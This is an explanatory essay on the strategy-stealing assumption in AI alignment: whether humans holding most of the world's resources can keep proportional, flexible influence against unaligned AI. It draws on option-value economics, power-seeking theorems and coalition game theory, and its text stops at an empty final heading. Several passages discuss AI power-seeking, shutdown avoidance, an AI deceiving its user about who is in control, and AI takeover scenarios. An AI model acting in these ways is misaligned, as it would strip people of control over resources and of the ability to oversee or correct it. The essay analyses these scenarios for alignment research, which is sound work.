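# Whether a group of humans can keep flexible influence over the long-term future

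## The question and the terms it needs

People who care about the very long-run future seldom know in detail what they want from it. One option is to gather influence now, in forms that will still be useful later, and choose the goals afterwards. *Flexible influence* is influence over the future that people can hold before deciding what to use it for. Whether a group of humans can keep such influence is a question in AI alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. The question arises because humans may come to share the world with capable AI systems whose goals are already fixed and differ from human goals.

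The best-known treatment is *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He asked whether humans would end up directing 99% of the long-run future if they controlled 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controlled the other 1%. He hoped for at least that much "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways things could turn out, which is compatible with a 1% chance that the AI takes everything. He drew the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at gathering influence, then by symmetry no group should expect less than the AI gets.

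The argument is about whether humans can keep a share, not how they come to hold a large one, so the figures are not a forecast. By the same reasoning, humans who started with 30% would keep about 30%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay in a comment, thought that humans would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves. He was less sure how the world would reach that starting point. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI systems anyway, and he expected unaligned AIs to get most of the resources in those scenarios.

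### The assumption, part by part

The symmetry holds only if the 99 groups do as well as the AI. Christiano calls this premise the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. This is demanding, because a single effective strategy that the AI can use and humans can't is enough to make it false.

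Commenters on the essay had the most trouble with the word "analogous". Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked what happens if the unaligned AI has a plan that the humans' AI cannot observe or understand. Christiano answered that the humans' AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than literally observing and copying it. "Stealing" is a game theory term for reasoning from a strategy that the opponent could have used. Wei Dai thought "strategy matching" would be clearer. The humans' AI needs a plan that is as good at gathering influence but has a different final purpose. In Christiano's plainest example, an aligned AI makes money exactly as an unaligned AI would, but puts it in a different bank account. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants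 only paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes whatever they think is valuable.

"Similarly sized" refers to resources and power, not the number of people. A firm of fifty people that owned a hundredth of the world's computers and land would be a larger group than a country of fifty million that owned a thousandth. But some influence depends on how many other people agree with you. Christiano's example is someone who prefers to collaborate with people who share their values. Another person can copy that strategy only if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can steal it from a minority but not the reverse.

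The phrase "a similar amount" is deliberately loose. If the human share fell once from 99% to 97%, the assumption would still be a fair approximation. A small disadvantage that recurred every year would be far more serious, because it would compound.

Influence is "flexible" if the group can still change the goal it serves. An AI with a fixed goal can turn resources straight into the thing it wants. People who have not settled their goal need resources they can still redirect, such as money, energy or computing power. A human group that matched the AI's growth by committing itself to a goal it later regretted would not have gained flexible influence.

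### Aligned and unaligned AI

Carlsmith argues that, at the limit of what technology allows, biological human labour will be "wildly uncompetitive" with other kinds. He therefore distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. In the same way, AI systems could do the competing while human values directed them. On this view, humans can keep their influence even after their work becomes obsolete, provided that the systems really serve the people they work for.

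That proviso is alignment. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted and was only wrong about what that was. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

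An unaligned AI pursues goals that its operators do not share, though it need not be hostile to anyone. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stereotypical example of a system that aims for many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing.

Alignment is about motives, so it isn't enough to make the strategy-stealing assumption hold, which also requires the humans' systems to be about as capable as their rivals. But without alignment, the assumption fails almost immediately. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building a very smart AI would help only people who wanted paperclips. Christiano thinks this is the most important way strategy-stealing is likely to fail.

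### Why decide later

The 2018 essay also distinguishes getting an AI to try to do what is right from working out what is right. Philosophers have made slow progress on the second problem, and nobody can promise a solution by the time powerful AI arrives. A group that had to solve it before competing would be at a large disadvantage against an AI with a simple goal.

Christiano's earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), gives a reason to think that people need not first finish deciding what they value. Whatever people value, if they care about the future they have reason to survive, acquire resources and defend themselves. He imagines one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the first started making happy people right away, the second could expand unchecked, so she also gathers resources, or joins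 with others to stop him, and uses her share for happy people later. If the opening phase is the same for nearly every goal, someone who has not yet chosen a goal loses little by going through it undecided. How far this holds is one of the main disputes about the whole argument.

There is also a positive case for waiting. In the same essay, Christiano observes that people mostly endorse their own "enlightened preferences", the ones they would have after more thought, and dislike locking in values they have hardly considered. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar case about society as a whole. It recommends aiming for a "waystation", a state from which society can reach a near-best future, whatever that future might look like. It compares society to a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but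 can see that a good education keeps options open.

### Weights and realizable outcomes

The assumption relies on a picture, which Christiano calls crude, in which two factors determine the long-run future: how much influence different preferences have, and which outcomes are possible at all. For example, if two groups want to fill a hundred galaxies with different things, physics and astronomy determine how many galaxies are within reach and what anyone can build in them, and the groups' relative influence determines how the galaxies are divided.

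Christiano expects the picture to become more accurate with time. As long as some available change would make everyone better off, every party has a reason to make it, so groups with different preferences should eventually approach efficient outcomes, where no such change remains. Which efficient outcome they reach depends on the weights.

Christiano thinks present choices can hardly alter the set of realizable outcomes, because that set depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet influence. The obvious exception is speed, since a civilisation that sets out sooner reaches more resources. But astronomical events take place over "millions of millennia", and human decisions shift the date of departure by decades. A fifty-year delay is one part in twenty million of a process that lasts a billion years. He concludes that what people do now matters mostly because it can change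 the relative weights of different preferences or cause extinction, which would leave human preferences with no weight.

Today, preferences get much of their weight from the resources their holders control, and this kind of influence seems easiest to match. Most resources are still unclaimed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that how countries, companies or individuals divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

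The step about efficiency is the weakest. Christiano concedes that it is not obvious, "especially in light of bargaining failures", and Wei Dai objected that coordination might stay hard, particularly across cosmic distances. Carlsmith describes a possible failure in which several parties race to colonise the universe and use up vast resources for speed, although all of them would rather go slower. Their relative weights might not change, but everyone would end up with less. If such races are likely, the agreements that people make or fail to make this century affect the total amount of resources available as well as how they are divided. Carlsmith regards this as the easier problem in one respect, because every party wants it solved.

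### Three claims under one name

People who invoke strategy-stealing often run together three claims:

- Humans can keep their share. Those who start with 99% of the influence still have about 99% of it later.
- Humans will use their share well. Having kept the option to decide, they will decide on something good.
- A proportional share is good enough. A future in which humans direct only as much as they started with is an acceptable one.

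In the comments, Christiano explained that he meant the assumption as a premise for arguments of the form "Under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome." Wei Dai replied that the essay's definition does not imply an OK outcome unless human values and the universe are such that a similar amount of flexible influence leads to a good outcome. He asked whether Christiano meant the definition alone or a stronger assumption that includes this condition, and guessed the stronger one. He also suggested separate terms, since both of them had been switching between the two meanings. Christiano's written definition covers only whether humans keep their share of influence, and it is clearest to use the name only for that.

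Wei Dai had noticed that the name was also used for the advice that people should work on *making* the assumption true. That advice is sound only if flexible influence would get people most of what they want and the assumption is not too hard to make true. Otherwise, they might do better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get governments to prevent it together. Christiano agreed that this research goal needed a better name.

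Christiano's most explicit estimate of how well humans would use their share is in the 2013 essay. Judged by his own values, he expected a future shaped by the mixture of humanity's long-term preferences to be worse than one shaped by his own by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". This is a guess, and he warned that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals. Even if it is right, a factor of ten is a large loss when humans have kept everything they started with. Deciding late may also lose value. Wei Dai raised the possibility that some highly consequential decisions have to be made early, meaning before much computation has taken place, whatever the calendar date. A group that put those decisions off while it raced for resources could keep its full share and still miss most of the value. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubted that computation in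 general would do this harm. He thought that working out better cooling for computers should be harmless, and that only learning things relevant to bargaining with other civilisations would use up the time for making those decisions.

Whether a proportional share is enough depends on how value grows with resources. For someone who thinks that twice as many happy people are twice as good, 99% of the universe is worth about 99% of the best outcome, and a 30% share would be a disaster. Someone who mainly wants people on Earth to be safe and comfortable could be content with a tiny fraction of the universe. In 2013, Christiano suspected that altruistic preferences would account for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. If he was right, then which humans hold the human share, and what they care about, could matter more than a few percentage points of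 resources gained from or lost to an AI.

### How much weight the assumption can bear

Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation good enough to act on, without claiming that it is really true, and he admits that no clean argument establishes it. In his essay, he offers it as a plausible default, then lists eleven ways it could fail and adds that someone who found enough of them might stop thinking of it as a default.

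Many of the forum's readers already doubted the assumption. In a later review of the posts of 2019, readers could rate how likely it was that the assumption is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". Of 23 named respondents, 18 answered below 50%, and the median answer was 28%. The sample is small and self-selected, so it shows little more than that people who knew the essay well could value it and doubt its premise. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, nominated the essay for that review because he thought the failures shed light on the problems people need to solve.

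Finnveden sorted the failures by cause. Some goals are easier to gather influence for than others. Real conflicts, unlike the games in Taylor's argument, are not zero-sum, so a party can gain by threatening to destroy what everyone wants. Humans also want things other than long-term influence, such as staying alive.

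## What flexible influence is

Influence is flexible if it can serve many different ends and its holder keeps control of it until they choose one. A group can lose either of these features and keep the other. A charity that has promised its whole budget to one project still runs its own accounts, but it can't spend the money on anything else. An investor who puts their savings into a Ponzi scheme loses control of money that could be used for many things.

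*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats power as roughly the same thing as flexible influence over the future. It compares people who hand high-level decisions to an AI system, expecting it to serve them, to an investor who puts savings into a Ponzi scheme. If the system pursues something else and doesn't stop when they tell it to, they lose that power for good, as the investor loses the savings.

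In a comment on his own essay, Christiano imagined a user who tells an AI to earn money and to ensure that the user keeps control of the business and its earnings. He pointed out that users often can't tell whether they are in control, so he meant their preferences-on-reflection, or what they would want after thinking well and being well informed, rather than what they say now. On this reading, a user whose AI deceives them has lost control even if every report they read is reassuring.

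Losing control of resources is worse than leaving them idle. Suppose humans hold 90 units of resources and an unaligned AI holds 10. If the humans leave 10 of their units unused, they still direct 80 of the 90 units in use, or 89%. If they give those 10 units to the AI, they direct 80 of 100, or 80%. Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, when they could have stayed out of the competition.

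Flexible influence is different from wealth, though wealth is what people most easily confuse it with. Influence over the future is a share, so a group can grow richer while its share shrinks. In the essay's example, an investor doubles their money every year while a rival who started with the same amount triples theirs. After ten years, the investor is about a thousand times richer but owns less than 2% of the pair's combined wealth.

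A human group must survive to make decisions later, so survival is necessary for flexible influence. But a group can survive without influence, as people would if they lived safely in a reserve while others decided everything outside it.

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can in practice change some feature of the world. A group that locked in its present values might have enormous influence, but it would have given up the chance to change its mind. Flexible influence requires the group to keep a secure hold on its resources while staying free to change its goals. Measures that secure the resources can easily fix the goals as well. For example, a founder who writes a purpose into a trust so that nobody can seize the money also makes it hard for anyone to replace that purpose with a better one.

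### What waiting is worth

In debates about nature conservation, economists studied the value of postponing a choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently analysed irreversible decisions. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

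The planners overlook the *quasi-option value*, which is the value of the information they would gain by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold very valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. Someone who commits today to keeping the forest for ever gets 320 or 60, but someone who waits can clear it if it lacks the information, and so gets 320 or 140. If the two cases were equally likely, the commitment would be worth 190 on average and waiting would be worth 230.

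Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Write K for the later benefit of keeping the land as it is and D for the later benefit of developing it, both unknown today, and E for an average over the possibilities. The quasi-option value is then

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]).

The first term is the average result for someone who learns K and D and then takes the larger. The second is the average result for someone who must choose today and so picks whichever has the larger average. The difference is never negative, since a person who learns the facts can ignore them and choose as they would have anyway. Delay can still be a mistake, because the formula leaves out anything lost by waiting.

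For example, a group might have 100 units of resources and two possible uses for them. Each use is equally likely to be the right one, and the wrong one is worth nothing, so committing now is worth 50 on average. Waiting uses up 10% of the resources. If p is the probability that the group finds the right use and acts on it after waiting, then waiting is worth 90p, which is more than 50 only if p exceeds 5/9 (about 0.56). A group that waits, learns nothing and then guesses has a p of 0.5, so it gets 45 on average and would have done better to guess at the start.

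The threshold is easier to meet than it looks if the group can still guess. Suppose deliberation gives a clear answer with probability q, and otherwise the group picks at random between the two options. It then chooses correctly with probability q + (1 − q)/2, and waiting is worthwhile if q is above one in nine. If the group instead loses its resources whenever deliberation gives no clear answer, it cannot guess, and q has to exceed 0.56. Even a group certain to find the right answer should not wait if it has less than a 56% chance of still holding the resources by then.

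There are two ways to measure the benefit in this example, and economists have sometimes treated them as the same. If waiting is certain to reveal the answer, the information raises the value of waiting from 45 to 90, a gain of 45. But waiting beats committing now by only 40, because committing now avoids the 10% loss. Fisher argued that quasi-option value was formally equivalent to the option value that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined for investors who can postpone a project. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished the two. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait (45 here), while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting over committing now (40 here), which is the figure a group needs when deciding whether to wait.

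The size of these values varies widely in practice. The OECD chapter reports a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the cost of giving up the chance to learn came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay for improvements. It also reports research on Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what a forest is worth. Delay can also do irreversible damage. The chapter gives the example of climate change, where warming continues while governments wait for better science. A group that waits to choose its goals while a rival expands faces a similar risk.

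A group also does not always face an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard results need changing when people can partially develop a site. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for holding back can fail for people who are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another. People who badly need resources now may reasonably spend some of them before working out their long-run goals.

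### A formal measure of power

Quasi-option value applies to one decision at a time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a measure for a whole situation. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state. For each goal there is a best possible plan from where the agent stands, and the value of that plan shows how well the agent could achieve the goal from there. The power of a state is the average of these values over a distribution of goals:

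POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the value of the best plan starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about each step compared with the one before. The fraction in front keeps the total finite for very patient agents.

In the simplest case, an agent can move to any of n outcomes and stay there. Each outcome's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent picks the one with the highest reward. The probability that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the highest reward averages n/(n + 1). This average is 0.5 with one outcome, 0.67 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten, and each further option adds less than the one before.

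This is closely related to the value of waiting. A group that had to pick one of three outcomes without knowing their rewards would expect a reward of 0.5. If it could learn the rewards first, it would expect 0.75, and the difference of 0.25 is its quasi-option value. But the agent in the model already knows its goal when it starts to act. For a group that is still deciding, the measure is an upper bound, which the group reaches only if deliberation succeeds and it loses nothing by deliberating.

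The result also depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing the futures open from different states. If the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, once the states are relabelled, the first state has at least as much power under most goals, where "most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They use this to prove that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

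The move that gives an agent the most power may not be the best one for its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example with two possible moves. The first leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is the best move with probability 1/3, while the second leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is the best move with probability 2/3. Seeking power can therefore take an agent that knows its goal away from the best move, but a group that is still undecided has more reason to seek power because it doesn't know which move it would want.

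### What the theorems leave open

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to using such results as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. He says the theorems concern keeping options open, which is very different from taking control of everyone else. For example, an agent that regards being shut down as the best outcome counts as seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, when it shuts itself down. Thorstad also separates what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering humans could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

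Another objection is that the agents in the models are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the models leave out the kind of reasoning that would let them consider why they shouldn't. Shuffling the rewards also doesn't account for the fact that designers choose rewards for a reason. Thorstad observes that most ways of shuffling the true moral values of actions would count against helping an old lady, but this is no reason to expect a decent agent to harm her.

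His most ingenious objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favour going in. One reply is that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. If so, the number of states was never a good guide to how the agent would treat shutdown either. If instead the agent would go in, designers could easily make it harmless by giving it a Dreamland to enter.

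Most of these objections don't affect Christiano's argument, because it doesn't depend on a theorem about what AI systems will try to do. He asks how humans would fare if an AI did compete for influence. Dreamland is an exception, because it counts against any attempt to measure influence by the number of options. A group that could only choose among a million ways of counting sheep would have very little influence. The options have to include things the group might turn out to want, so for an undecided group the average should be taken over its uncertainty about its preferences-on-reflection. That makes the choice of distribution much less arbitrary, but it also means that two groups in the same situation can have different amounts of power.

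### Hard cases

Money is flexible because its holder can exchange it for almost anything for sale, as long as other people accept it and courts protect it. Land is less flexible, especially if the owner can't sell it. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in a single step, the difference in power between them disappears as the agent becomes more patient. By that reasoning, whether a patient group holds money or land hardly matters if it can exchange one for the other quickly and without loss, but matters a great deal if the exchange is slow or one-way. For example, an owner who clears an ancient forest can't buy it back at any price.

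A single vote can support any option on the ballot, but the voter can't save it for later, and its effect depends on how everyone else votes. A lasting right to vote is much closer to flexible influence, because the voter can change their mind between elections.

Seats in a parliament can be less flexible than they look. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, and 51 votes are enough to cut public spending, but an obscure rule requires 60 votes to raise it. A bloc with 45 seats needs 6 allies if it wants cuts and 15 if it wants new programmes. Its seats are not *value-neutral*, because they aren't equally effective for every goal. A bloc that hasn't yet decided what it wants would therefore be wrong to assume that it has 45% of the influence either way. A rival that already knows its goal will have looked for rules that help it, which the undecided bloc has no particular reason to do.

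An endowment with fixed terms is a large and durable form of influence, but not a flexible one. If a fund must pay for lighthouse keepers for ever, its trustees run it but can't decide what it is for. If the trustees may revise the terms, they gain flexibility, but the founder's group keeps flexible influence only if they answer to it. Real endowments have faced this problem for centuries.

The tenth worry on Christiano's list concerns simulations. He thinks civilisations like ours mostly affect the long-run future by eventually settling space. But many such civilisations might exist inside simulations, and affecting how those simulations turn out could be another important form of influence. He had no particular reason to think strategy-stealing would fail there, though he found it hard to say what good strategies would look like. This kind of influence fits the definition badly, because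 if whoever runs a simulation responds to how a civilisation behaves, the civilisation's influence comes from its behaviour, and it may have nothing it can store up and direct later. A group that spent its early years gathering resources would already have shown the simulators how it behaves under competition, whatever it decided afterwards.

### Whether there is one scale of influence

In the parliament, the same seats are more useful for one goal than for another. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* raises a far more serious version of this problem. If all humans died, an AI that wanted paperclips might gain power, while humanity would not. The AI can therefore gain from something that no human group could benefit from copying.

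In Turner and colleagues' terms, the same event raises the average over one distribution of goals and lowers it over another. Suppose a plague would raise the paperclip maker's power from 0.6 to 0.7 and reduce humanity's from 0.6 to zero. No single number for "influence" can represent both changes. Other events, such as finding a cheap new source of energy, are good for nearly any goal, and a common scale works well for those. So we can expect at most a partial ranking, in which some situations are better than others for every party and many can't be ranked until someone says whose goals count.

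Many actions that serve only one goal are harmless in this respect. If an AI with 10% of the power uses it all to make paperclips, humans lose 10% of the future and no more. The essay is about strategies that increase the AI's share. Its author hopes humans can copy these strategies, but the plague shows that they sometimes can't.

Christiano's argument can do without a common scale, but each side then needs a measure of how well it could do by its own values. For every action that would improve the AI's position on its measure, humans must have an action that would improve theirs by about as much on their own. The two actions may be quite different. If an AI would gain by destroying its human rivals, for example, the matching human action might be to disable the AI. This condition resembles Turner and colleagues' test for whether one set of options contains a copy of another, because the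 human options need only match the AI's after relabelling. They may not match, because a machine that can run without air or food can attack people in ways that they can't attack it.

The essay suggests copying how the AI thinks instead of what it does. Humans would take whatever reasoning finds a clever plan to kill everyone and use it to find plans that serve human ends. This removes any advantage in cleverness, but a planner with a harder task will still do worse. Finnveden's *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists several reasons to expect this. For example, it is easier to build AIs and institutions for goals whose success is easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals.

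If the two measures disagree about only a few kinds of event, a narrower version of the argument can still hold. Humans and AI would compete over energy, computing power and territory, which are useful for almost any goal, and a human group could hope to match an AI of the same size in that competition. Humans would need a separate defence against events that help the AI by harming humans, and the resources for that defence would come out of their share.

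## The symmetry argument for keeping a proportional share

The argument that humans with 99% of the world's resources could keep 99% of the influence is named after a proof about board games. Its mathematics comes from Taylor's work on coalitions, which has less in common with that proof than the name suggests.

### Strategy stealing in board games

In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the first to get five in a row wins. Suppose Ann moves first, and Bob has a strategy that wins whatever she does. Ann could put her first stone anywhere, ignore it, and use Bob's strategy herself as if she were moving second. If the strategy required a move where her spare stone already was, she would play somewhere else, and the new stone would become the spare. An extra stone of her own can't hurt her, so she would win. But Bob would also win, because his strategy beats anything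 Ann does. They can't both win, so Bob can't have such a strategy.

In a finite game like this, with no luck and nothing hidden, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Since Bob can't force a win, Ann can always get at least a draw, and in a game where draws are impossible she can always win. The proof doesn't identify the moves she needs, and she might have to search an enormous number of positions to find them. Among human gomoku players, the second player often wins.

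The proof works only if both players have the same moves, with the same results, and if an extra move never hurts. Go is not symmetric when White receives *komi*, a bonus that makes up for Black's moving first. Black can pass on the first turn to become the player who replies, but still doesn't get the bonus. On the standard board of 361 points, with a komi of 7.5, White needs 177 points to win, while Black needs 185.

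In chess, an extra move can hurt. Players can't pass, and in a position called *zugzwang* every legal move makes things worse for the player who has to move, for example when a king must step away from the pawn it guards. This proof therefore can't rule out a forced win for Black, though few people believe one exists.

Hardly any of this applies to the long-term future, where many parties act at once and divide the available resources. Even a proof that an unaligned AI had no guaranteed win would not settle how much humans get. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a forum post that compares the ways people use the term, recommends keeping the intuitions about competition and dropping most of the board-game theory. The useful intuition is that a player with the same options as a rival need not do worse. The board games also give a reason for caution, because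 they show that a good strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it.

### Dividing a fixed prize

Taylor's model is a game with n players, in which each player submits one action and all of them do so at the same time. A rule then divides a single prize among them. Player i's share is

s_i(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions and x is some fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1, which makes it a *unit-sum game*. The game is *symmetric* if rearranging the actions among the players rearranges the shares in the same way. A player's share then depends on what everyone did and never on who the player is.

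A *coalition* is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its *policy* is a probability distribution over the combinations of actions its members could take, so they can coordinate their random choices. For example, two members could toss one coin and both go north on heads or south on tails.

We can apply the model to humans and AI by letting each player stand for an equal share of the world's resources. If there are 100 players and humans hold 99% of the resources, humans are a coalition of 99 players.

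Taylor's Theorem 2 proves that a large coalition can keep its share by copying its rival. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k of 2 or more. Then, whatever policy everyone else uses, the coalition has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation. The proof goes as follows.

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival with m players. The rival has at most 1/k of all the players, so the coalition has at least (k − 1)m.
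2. The coalition forms k − 1 teams of m players each. Any players left over do whatever they like.
3. Each team draws its actions from the same distribution that the rival uses, independently of the other teams.
4. If a team and the rival changed places, every combination of actions would be exactly as likely as before. Since the game is symmetric, each team must expect the same share as the rival. Call this share v.
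5. The k − 1 teams and the rival can't expect more than the whole prize between them, so kv ≤ 1, and v is at most 1/k.
6. The coalition gets everything that the rival doesn't, which is 1 − v, or at least (k − 1)/k.

With 99% against 1%, the rival is a single player and k is 100. The 99 human players each copy it, nobody is left over, and each of the 100 players expects 1% of the prize. The humans therefore get 99% on average, even if most of their copies fail. If the AI's plan is to seize the only factory that makes some vital component, and 99 human groups try the same thing, each of the 100 players has a 1% chance of getting it. Humans would therefore end up with the factory 99 times out of 100.

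If the humans hold 90% and the rival holds 10%, the rival has ten players and k is 10. The humans form nine teams of ten. Each team has to be as large as the rival because the rival's plan may depend on all ten players acting together, with some building power stations while others make chips or guard the site. Each team expects 10% of the prize, so the humans together expect 90%. If two AIs held 5% each, the humans would copy the pair.

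Taylor was interested in copying because of the unknown fact x. Suppose that a valuable fuel lies either to the north or to the south, and the rival goes north with a probability of 70%. If the humans also go north with a probability of 70%, they will do as well as the rival on average, wherever the fuel is. They only need to know the rival's policy, so it doesn't matter if the rival is better at judging where the fuel is.

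### Why minorities get no guarantee

When the teams divide evenly, copying gives the humans exactly their proportional share. Taylor's Theorem 1 concerns games in which a majority can get much more than its proportional share, leaving the minority with less.

In one such game, each of 100 players picks a number from 1 to 1,000. The players who picked the most popular number split the prize equally, and everyone else gets nothing. If 60 players form a coalition, they can secretly draw a number at random and all pick it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. Each of the other 40 has one chance in a thousand of guessing it, so together they expect less than 0.1% of the prize. A minority of 49 facing a coalition of 51 would also expect less than 0.1%. With enough numbers to choose from, a majority's expected share can come as close to 100% as anyone likes.

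No strategy can therefore guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game. Taylor's theorem doesn't show that the argument holds for 99% against 1% "or any other ratio", as a commenter on the 2021 post thought it probably did. Suppose humans start with 30% and seven AIs hold 10% each. If the AIs use the same policy independently, the humans can form three teams of the same size and keep their 30%. If the AIs act as one, they can shut the humans out in a game like the one with the numbers. So the claim that a human minority would keep about the same share needs the further assumption that large groups gain nothing from acting together.

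*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* observes that if humanity gave away half of its power by mistake, it would still have the other half. This is reassuring but has the same gap, because whether humanity could keep that half depends on how much power it had before the mistake. In Taylor's model, humans who fell from 100% to 50% could still guarantee themselves 50%, but humans who fell from 90% to 45% would have become a minority, and the theorem would guarantee them nothing.

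The majority's advantage in the number game depends on keeping its number secret. If the other 40 players learn it, they pick it too and get 40% of the prize. Taylor pointed out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large coalition shouldn't count on a secret that all its members share. Copying doesn't require such a secret, because each team makes its own random choices and no team has to keep a secret among more players than the rival does.

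A coalition's strength also depends on how well its members can communicate. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak et al., 2024) studies symmetric games in which all players but one form a coalition against the remaining player. It distinguishes the outcome when everyone plays the same equilibrium strategy from what the coalition can achieve with partial or full communication. In the number game, members who can talk at the last moment can agree on a new number every time, while members who had to choose one long in advance would be vulnerable if it leaked. A human majority spread over many countries and companies is probably more like the second group, so it would be unwise to rely on strategies that need everyone to act as one.

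### How a majority can lose

A majority can do worse than its proportional share even if a coalition can always copy its rival, because some players are left over after the copying. When Taylor published her theorems, one reader argued that Theorem 2 amounted only to the symmetry argument that copying guarantees a majority at least its proportional share, then withdrew the claim because it is false.

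In one simple game, five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less common colour win. Every loser pays 1, and the winners split the money equally. If everyone picks the same colour, nobody pays. Two of the players form a pair and pick one of each colour. The other three form a trio, and they may even look at the pair's choices before making their own.

If the trio all pick blue, there are four blues and one red. The trio loses 3 and the pair gains 3, because one of its players gains 4 and the other loses 1. If the trio picks two blues and one red, there are three blues and two reds. The three blues pay 1 each, so each red gets 1.5. The trio loses 2 and gains 1.5, which leaves it down 0.5 and the pair up 0.5. The other two possibilities are the same with the colours reversed, so the trio always loses at least 0.5.

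To turn this into a unit-sum game, we add 1 to every player's result, so that nobody ends up below zero, and divide by five. The most the trio can guarantee itself is then (3 − 0.5)/5, or 50% of the prize, although it has 60% of the players. This equals the bound in Taylor's theorem, because a trio has room for one team of two and so k is 2. Her bound is therefore *sharp*, meaning that no better guarantee can hold for every symmetric game. Versions of the game with more colours show that the bound is also sharp for coalitions of other sizes.

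In the trio's best strategy, two members copy the pair and do just as well. The third is stuck on the larger side and loses everything. Two members would do better by forming their own pair, splitting their winnings and leaving the third to bear the loss. A human coalition in this position would have to compensate its losing member or risk breaking up.

In this game, a coalition of four out of seven players can split evenly between the colours and win against the other three. It then gets at least two-thirds of the prize with 57% of the players, though being a majority isn't what matters. But a general guarantee has to cover the worst game, and the leftover players can make that guarantee much weaker than a proportional share.

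| Share of players in the coalition | Rival-sized teams it can form | Share it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 66% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 85% | 5 | 83.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

A coalition's guaranteed share falls furthest below proportional when it holds just under two-thirds and can lose almost 17 percentage points. The loss is negligible for large majorities. For example, a coalition with 89% can guarantee itself 88.9%.

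### From the game to the world

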